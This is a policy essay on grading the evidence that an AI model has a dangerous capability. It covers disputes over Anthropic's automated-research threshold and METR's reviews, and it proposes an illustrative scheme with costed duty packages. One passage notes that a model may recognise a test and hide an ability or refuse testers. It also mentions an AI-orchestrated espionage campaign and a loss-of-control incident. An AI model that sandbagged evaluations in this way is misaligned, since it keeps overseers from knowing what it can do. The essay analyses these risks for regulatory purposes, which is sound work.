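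Some of these changes make the policy clearer or strengthen oversight. Still, Anthropic set out the AI research threshold three different ways in under five months, and it admits in its changelog that the threshold has been difficult to define in practice.

### A threshold met by expectation

That threshold was the subject of a public dispute in late 2026. Anthropic considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is plausibly a major reason. Doubling means that one year brings as much progress as two years normally would. In the policy's example, a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows 9-fold each year, so doubled progress would multiply it by 9², or 81.

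METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had already judged in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support the conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. The next Risk Report is dated 14 August and covers the period up to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In that report, Anthropic put the acceleration at less than a factor of two.

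METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed in November that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner's newsletter article comparing the documents, *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from figures in the private version. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold.

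In the policy's own example, a factor of 1.97 would mean a 76-fold gain in a year (9^1.97) instead of an 81-fold one. Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough for that difference to matter, but a yes-or-no threshold puts the two results on opposite sides. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but was giving a personal view, without access to the unredacted report.

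Within days, Anthropic gave two answers to the question. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, it judged that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". On 10 November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, Anthropic stated that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. As Zinner points out, both can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the company's whole research effort.

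The policy allows this because Anthropic can count doubled progress that it either observes or expects. That rule is sensible for a fast-moving hazard, because by the time benchmark results prove that research has sped up, the faster research has already happened. But outsiders have to take the forecast on trust, since the filing does not specify the future models or how much acceleration the company expects. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. ECHA, by contrast, publishes the dossier behind a proposed harmonised classification.

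The declaration is only weak evidence that lighter consequences make companies more candid, because a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose important risks to investors.

On 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The company's policy requires a delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors or when competitors have stronger safeguards. Otherwise the company may choose whether to pause. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), describes its recent measures as voluntary first steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants legislation to require risk assessments, audits and evaluators who work inside AI companies.

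### Suspicion without grades

AI developers already act on suspicion, sometimes to their own considerable disadvantage, but they lack a shared way to describe how strong that suspicion is. "Cannot rule out", "no definitive evidence", an alert threshold and "uncertain" could all refer to the same strength of evidence or to four different ones. Two companies with identical test results could therefore reach different conclusions without either breaking a rule. Toxicologists also disagree about the same dossier, but they can at least argue about whether it meets a shared written definition of limited evidence.

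The consequences of suspicion vary just as much. Suspicion led to a full set of safeguards for ChatGPT agent, more testing for Gemini 2.5 Pro and an extra report for Claude Opus 4.6. Some of these differences may be justified, because the dangers differ. But no law sets a minimum response for each level of evidence, so a company can reduce its response when the cost rises, and a rival with the same evidence can do less. Precautions can also fail. The Next Web reports that Anthropic left its biological weapons filters off for some contractors' chats for eleven months, which the company disclosed in its August report. Anthropic's policy provides for internal investigation of breaches but sets no penalty.

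The company also makes the final decision. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. This resembles self-classification by a chemical supplier, except that no authority can replace the company's decision with a binding one. The European Commission can decide that a model has systemic risk, but that is a much broader question than whether the model could help a novice make a weapon. METR could publish its view that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the threshold by July, but this did not oblige Anthropic to act.

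## Designing AI duties keyed to graded evidence

This section describes an illustrative scheme that no government or company has adopted. The scheme grades the evidence that an AI model has one dangerous capability, and the developer's duties depend on the grade. All the costs and probabilities are invented, but working through them shows which decisions a legislator would have to make.

### Published proposals

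The closest published proposal is a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *do ai biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*. It argues that thresholds describing a finished weapon are biased towards finding that a model has not crossed them. Nobody can ethically test whether a model could take someone through every step of making a biological weapon, so a developer only has evidence about parts of the process. One missing or uncertain part is enough to conclude that the model is below the threshold. Anthropic concluded that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons, but added protective measures that the threshold did not require.

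The post proposes keeping such thresholds and adding warning levels below them. Each level would depend on a measurement developers can make, such as how long people take to finish a task with the model's help or how often a human has to correct it. Developers would commit in advance to which results trigger each level, so partial evidence would lead to more protection. The weakness is that these levels still mix ability with evidence, as Google DeepMind's alert thresholds do.

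Other proposals scale duties to risk. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) recommends tiers based on expected harm, with the safeguards for each tier fixed in advance. Anthropic plans to publish a "regulatory ladder" of policies that scale with the risk.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) come closer to grading duties by evidence. They separate limits on what developers may do with AI from rules about how developers work, such as registration, risk assessments and incident reports. They argue that thin evidence can justify postponing the limits but is a reason to adopt the rules now, because the rules produce evidence. This amounts to a two-step scheme, and the illustration below adds more steps and defines the evidence for each.

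### One capability and one severity

A grade can measure evidence alone only if everything else, including the severity of the harm, stays fixed. The second of the tiers that the Future of Life Institute (2023) adapted from Anthropic's combines severity with evidence. It covers models with "potential for minor harm" that show "early signs of dangerous capabilities". A model could be placed there because it can do only minor damage or because testers have seen only hints that it could do serious damage, and these two cases call for different responses.

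The illustration therefore uses a single claim about a model:

*The model enables a person with no hacking expertise to break into the control systems of an electricity network and cut off at least 100,000 homes for a day.*

To make the claim precise, testers switch off the model's safeguards, give it any tools an ordinary user could easily obtain, and compare the result with what the same person could do using a search engine and existing software. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) also recommends measuring increases in risk against a suitable base case.

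A cyberattack is an easier example than a biological weapon because testers can attack a replica of a network without hurting anyone. Caputo and colleagues also expect numerical estimates to work relatively well in cybersecurity. Organisations already report incidents, and minor attacks using AI will probably come before major ones. A legislator would need a separate claim, with its own grades, for biological weapons or for a blackout of ten million homes.

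### The grades

| Grade | Evidence for the claim |
|---|---|
| Known | Investigators have confirmed that a non-expert used the model this way, or a decisive controlled study shows that non-experts can |
| Presumed | Good proxy tests by at least two separate teams consistently support the claim |
| Suspected | Some results support the claim, but they are limited or conflicting |
| Not classified: tested and negative | Adequate tests found no significant support for the claim |
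| Not classified: not tested | Nobody has run adequate tests |

A proxy test measures something close to the capability, such as whether the model can break into a replica network on its own. It serves the same role as animal studies do for Category 1B carcinogens. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) supports using such evidence, arguing that policy should draw on modelling, simulations and adversarial testing as well as on harm that has already happened.

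A controlled study would give some non-experts the model and others only ordinary tools, and ask both groups to cut the power in the replica. Suppose 12 of 40 people succeed with the model and 2 of 40 without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in its favour would occur about 0.3% of the time. A well-run study with that result would support "known". If 3 of 10 succeed with the model and none of 10 without it, the success rate with the model is still 30%, but a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 11% of the time. On its own, the smaller study supports only "suspected".

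Carnegie Endowment (2024) proposes a useful way to choose the tests, starting with "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that anyone could run in principle. These are expensive but close to the real task, and cheaper tests can be designed around them. A cheaper test is good if a model that fails it would almost certainly fail the limit eval too.

That standard matters most for negative results. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test establishes only a lower bound on what a model can do. Testers would therefore have to show that they tried hard to bring out an ability before grading the model "tested and negative" for it. If a developer ran a few quick tests and found nothing, the model would stay in "not tested". Chemical labels do not distinguish between these two categories, but a public register of AI grades should.

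An invented model could move through the grades like this:

| Evidence so far | Grade |
|---|---|
| The developer has not tested this capability | Not tested |
| The model passes written exercises on network security but fails to break into a replica network | Suspected |
| With better tools, it breaks into replicas built by two separate teams | Presumed |
| In the larger controlled study, 12 of 40 people succeed with it and 2 of 40 without it | Known |

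Evidence can also lower a model's grade. Suppose that, before the controlled study, one team discovers that its replica used a password no real operator would choose. That leaves only one good test, so the model returns to "suspected". To reach "tested and negative", someone would also have to explain why the other team's result was wrong. As in CLP, lowering a grade would take more complete information than raising it.

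A model could also move down a grade if operators fix the weaknesses it exploits, which has no real counterpart in chemistry. The claim behind the grade would then be false even though the model is the same, so each grade should have a review date.

### Matching duties to expected loss

Suppose that a model with this capability would cause an expected harm of 1,000 if the developer released it with no safeguards. That figure already allows for the chance that nobody misuses it. A model without the capability causes none of this harm. The legislator can choose among three packages of duties, each of which includes the one before:

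| Package | Main duties | Total cost | Harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep records of use and report incidents | 1 | 5% |
| B | Also check users' identities, block requests for attacks and protect the model from theft | 21 | 45% |
| C | Also restrict access to approved organisations | 300 | 90% |

The costs include what users lose when they cannot get the model. Moving to a stricter package is justified when:

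probability that the model has the capability × extra harm prevented > extra cost

Package A prevents harm of 50 at a cost of 1, so it is worthwhile above a probability of 1 ÷ 50, or 2%. Package B prevents 400 more than A and costs 20 more, so it becomes the better choice above 20 ÷ 400, or 5%. Package C prevents another 450 and costs another 279, so it becomes the best choice above 279 ÷ 450, or 62%.

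The next table gives the total expected cost, which is the cost of the package plus the expected harm that remains. The lowest figure in each row is in bold.

| Probability of the capability | No duty | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | **10** | 10.5 | 26.5 | 301 |
| 3% | 30 | **29.5** | 37.5 | 303 |
| 30% | 300 | 286 | **186** | 330 |
| 80% | 800 | 761 | 461 | **380** |

At 30%, the strictest package is worse than no duty, because it costs 300 and prevents an expected harm of only 270. Package B costs much less and still prevents almost half the harm. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that precaution is commonly criticized for failing a cost-benefit test. Here a legislator can act on a suspicion that is probably wrong and still pass that test if the duty is cheap enough.

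Package B is the best choice between 5% and 62%, so an authority would not need a precise probability to choose it. Uncertainty about the harm is a bigger problem. If the harm were 10,000 instead of 1,000 and nothing else changed, the switching points would fall to 0.2%, 0.5% and 6.2%, and package C would be the best choice at a probability of 30%. Two experts who agreed about the evidence could therefore still disagree about the duty if they estimated the harm differently.

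### Grades are not probabilities

"Known", "presumed" and "suspected" rank evidence by strength, but they do not supply the probabilities that the calculation needs. *Is There a Role for Qualitative Risk Assessment?* (2013) makes the same point about IARC's terms for carcinogens. "Suspected" might mean a 3% chance for one capability and a 40% chance for another, depending on how often the tests for each give false alarms.

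Giving package A to suspected models, B to presumed models and C to known models would be too lenient for the first two grades if suspected models have the capability 20% of the time and presumed ones 70% of the time. For a suspected model, the total expected cost would be 191 under package A and 131 under B. For a presumed model, it would be 406 under B and 370 under C. Presumed and known models should therefore both get package C, much as most EU laws treat Categories 1A and 1B alike.

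Someone still has to estimate the probabilities. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) held a workshop with 22 experts and report in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that there is no consensus on the best method. An authority could begin by publishing expert estimates, then count how many models suspected of having a capability later turned out to have it. That record would take years to build and would include few cases for rare capabilities.

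In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority first set an acceptable probability of failure, which is a political decision, and that a statistical test then check whether the system meets it. The same division of labour would suit this scheme, with legislators setting the value of the harm and evaluators judging the evidence. But the test itself would not help here, because it measures how often a system fails by accident and leaves out deliberate attacks.

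Raman and colleagues recommend adding a safety margin when estimates are uncertain. In this calculation, uncertainty about the probability does not by itself justify one. Expected cost rises linearly with the probability, so if experts think the probability could be anywhere between 20% and 40%, the best package is the one for their average estimate. A margin makes sense if the estimates tend to be too low, perhaps because they come from the developer, or if society wants to pay extra to avoid an irreversible disaster.

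### A duty to test

A developer could avoid all three grades by producing no data, as makers of untested chemicals can. *Can the regulation of hazardous substances help us think about regulation*, a blog post written as a thought experiment, considers applying the approach behind REACH's "no data, no market" rule to certain uses of AI, such as facial recognition. Companies would register their systems, test them using agreed methods and share the costs.

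A milder rule would let an untested model onto the market but apply package B until there were adequate test results. If 10% of untested models had the capability, B would have a total expected cost of 76, compared with 96 for A. Models that tested negative would need no package if only 1% of them had the capability. The maker of a harmless model would have a reason to test it, because a negative result would remove the duties in package B. Chemical companies often have a reason not to test.

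The law must also define which models need testing. Computing power is a usable trigger because capabilities often become clear only after training or release, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) points out. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes testing duties for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer also earns over $500 million from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. In the full proposal (2026), Anthropic accepts that a threshold based on capabilities may make sense later, because dangerous models could become cheaper to train.

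A threshold based on computing power could miss a small model trained on specialised data. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that such systems might be dangerous in one area despite poor general scores. An authority would therefore need the power to order a test of any model when it has specific grounds for concern.

Tests cost money and delay releases. Mougán, Morlock and colleagues (2026), in *The Science and Practice of Proportionality in AI Risk Evaluations*, argue that an evaluation should give meaningful information about risk without an excessive burden. The expected-loss calculation can put a value on that information. At a probability of 30%, package B has a total expected cost of 186. Suppose that a perfect test becomes available. The 30% of models that have the capability would get package C, at a cost of 300 plus the remaining harm of 100. The other 70% would need no duties.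 The average cost would be:

0.30 × (300 + 100) + 0.70 × 0 = 120

The perfect test is therefore worth up to 66. The hypothetical quick test in the previous section, which every dangerous model and 80% of harmless ones passed, would be worth only about 3, because it changes the decision only for the 14% of models that fail it and saves 21 on each. One hard test could be worth twenty times as much as a quick one, so a law that asked for many quick tests could burden developers and give the authority almost no information.

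### An independent classifier

The developer should supply data but not choose the grade. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, warn of "risk hacking", in which companies that control how risk is measured use that control to reach a lower risk class. The AI Act already leaves some room for this, because a company whose system falls within a listed high-risk area can avoid the high-risk rules by declaring that the system poses no significant risk.

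Anthropic's proposal would require large developers to hire at least one qualified independent evaluator, who would publish a review of their tests and risk reports. It would also let the government block or deter dangerous releases. Outside review would be an improvement, but an evaluator who depends on the developer for the next contract has a reason to be lenient. In the illustrative scheme, the authority would choose the evaluator and charge the developer for the review. A committee of experts would recommend a grade, and a public body would give it legal force, as RAC and the Commission do for chemicals.

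Linking the grade to market access would also improve the tests. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines approval regulation, in which a company must test its product and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow the product. Because drug companies need approval, regulators can insist on particular testing methods. A company with more products on the way also has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

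The committee would have to write reasons that can survive a court challenge. The titanium dioxide classification failed in court because RAC had overlooked one relevant factor. For an AI model, the reasons should at least cover which tools the testers used, how hard they tried to bring out the ability, whether the model had seen the test questions in training, and whether the grade would change if a disputed result were left out. Publishing some of this would help attackers. Casper and colleagues suggest giving the authorities full documents and the public redacted ones, and a court could see the full version too.

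Writing careful reasons for a grade takes time, and chemical classifications take years. The authority could issue a provisional grade within weeks that expires after six months unless the committee confirms it with full reasons. The developer would follow the provisional grade in the meantime. This would sometimes impose package B or C on a harmless model for half a year, so compensation or a quick appeal might be necessary.

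### Exemptions by use

A company that protects electricity networks needs to find their weaknesses before attackers do. Package C would therefore let approved organisations use a model that the public could not. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) argues that existing frameworks set out what developers should do as capabilities rise but offer little guidance on who may obtain those capabilities. It proposes using the same thresholds and evaluations to assign tiers of access.

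An AI exemption could combine the exception for professionals in some REACH bans with the case-by-case applications in cosmetics law. A network operator would apply for access, explain why a less capable model would not be enough, and keep records of what its staff used the model for.

Exemptions also create a way around the rules. A criminal could steal an approved user's password or set up a company that looks legitimate. The developer can at least cut off a user who breaks the conditions if the model stays on its servers, but not after handing over a copy, so an exemption for copies should be much harder to get.

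### Differences between chemicals and AI models

Carpenter and Ezell list conditions that help approval regulation work for medicines: the regulator can identify the product, knows most of the harms to look for, and can see whether the company has developed and tested something. They argue that the most advanced AI models fit these conditions poorly, because it is hard to say where the product begins and ends, many of the possible harms are unfamiliar, and several companies may contribute to one system. Industrial chemicals are closer to medicines in these respects, so a classification scheme borrowed from chemicals has the same problems when applied to AI.

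A solvent is the same substance in every factory, but a model's abilities depend on what people add to it. Tools for running programs can make it more dangerous, and filters can make it less so. Jackson and colleagues prefer to assess the whole system, including its tools, while Raman and colleagues concentrate on the underlying model. The illustrative scheme could use both approaches. It would grade the model with good tools and its safeguards off, because safeguards can fail and someone who steals the model can remove them. The authority would then count any safeguards the developer already has towards the required package. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar order in companies' own frameworks, which commonly require developers to test capabilities before safeguards are applied and analyse the remaining risk afterwards. A major new tool would trigger a new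 assessment, although nobody can test every combination that users might build.

Models also change faster than studies finish. The best answer is to let evidence of a hazard carry over to the next model, but not evidence against one. A successor that performs at least as well on general tests would start in the "presumed" category if the old model was a known or presumed hazard, and in the "suspected" category if the old model was a suspected one. CLP treats untested dyes that resemble benzidine in a similar way. Caputo and colleagues also recommend classifying a system repeatedly, starting with estimates before training and continuing after release. There is still a gap when a model has an ability that no earlier model had.

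Unlike a rat in an experiment, a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It could hide an ability, or refuse a request from a tester that it would accept from a user. Its behaviour can also vary without any deception. Levy and Perl cite research in which minor changes of wording made leading models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

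This problem makes negative results less reliable than positive ones. A model that breaks into a realistic replica has the ability, even if it recognised the test. A failure is much weaker evidence, so the scheme could refuse a "tested and negative" result whenever there is evidence that the model recognised the test and may have held back. The model would then count as untested and stay under package B. The drawback is that some harmless models would stay there until researchers found better testing methods, but this would give developers a reason to pay for that research.

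Once a developer publishes an AI model for download, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, whereas making more of a solvent requires a factory. The developer also cannot recall those copies the way a manufacturer can recall drums of solvent. The authority would therefore have to grade such models before release.

### Waiting for a catastrophe

The top grade accepts a controlled study as well as confirmed use of a model to cause a disaster, which partly answers the objection that the grade would come only after a disaster had happened. Smaller incidents can also provide early evidence. Anthropic reports that in late 2025 it disrupted the first reported cyber espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* describes an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an early example of strong capabilities combining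 with a loss of control. Similar cases could support a suspicion that a non-expert can use a model to black out 100,000 homes, though neither of these incidents would prove it.

For biological weapons, a complete test would be unethical and smaller incidents may never happen, so the "known" grade might stay empty until an attack. That grade is also empty for chemicals that cause heritable mutations, but EU law can still control them because its strict duties begin at "presumed". An AI law should also begin its strongest protections at "presumed".

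### Lobbying at the boundaries

More grades mean more boundaries to dispute. While the EU was drafting the AI Act, Google (2023) cautioned against several overlapping tiers with unclear definitions, and doubted that the proposed thresholds measured risk well in such a young field. Google had an interest in lighter rules, but the history of chemical regulation supports part of its concern, since companies have fought hardest where a change of category costs them most.

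The size of each step therefore matters more than the number of steps. In the illustration, moving from no duty to A costs 1, from A to B costs 20, and from B to C costs 279. Almost all the lobbying would concern the last step. Adding a package between B and C that cost 120 and prevented 70% of the harm would split that step into two, of 99 and 180. At a probability of 62%, B and C each have a total expected cost of 362, and the new package would have one of 306. The authority would have one more boundary to defend, but companies would gain less by winning any single dispute.

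### The case for one binary rule

A single threshold with one set of duties is easier to explain and enforce than graded duties, and may be harder to erode. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes METR's policy director, who feared that giving up "binary thresholds" could allow a "frog-boiling effect", with danger rising so gradually that nobody reacts. Graded duties reduce this risk only if the law sets each response in advance and the developer cannot change it.

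How much a binary rule loses depends on which package it uses. If package C is the only option, the rule should apply above a probability of 33%, where the expected harm prevented equals the cost of the package. At 30% the rule would impose nothing, and the total expected cost would be 300, compared with 186 under the full scheme. If package B is the only option, the rule should apply above about 5%, and it would do as well as the full scheme at almost every probability up to 62%. At 80% the total expected cost would be 461, compared with 380 under the full scheme.

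So a binary rule with moderate duties and a low threshold of evidence would achieve much of what the graded scheme does, at least with these figures. It would be a sensible first law for a government with few qualified evaluators. Anthropic similarly suggests that policymakers could begin with a lighter approach and adapt it as models and evaluation improve. A binary rule that combines very expensive duties with a demand for near-certainty should be avoided, because it does nothing about a model that is probably dangerous until someone can prove the danger.
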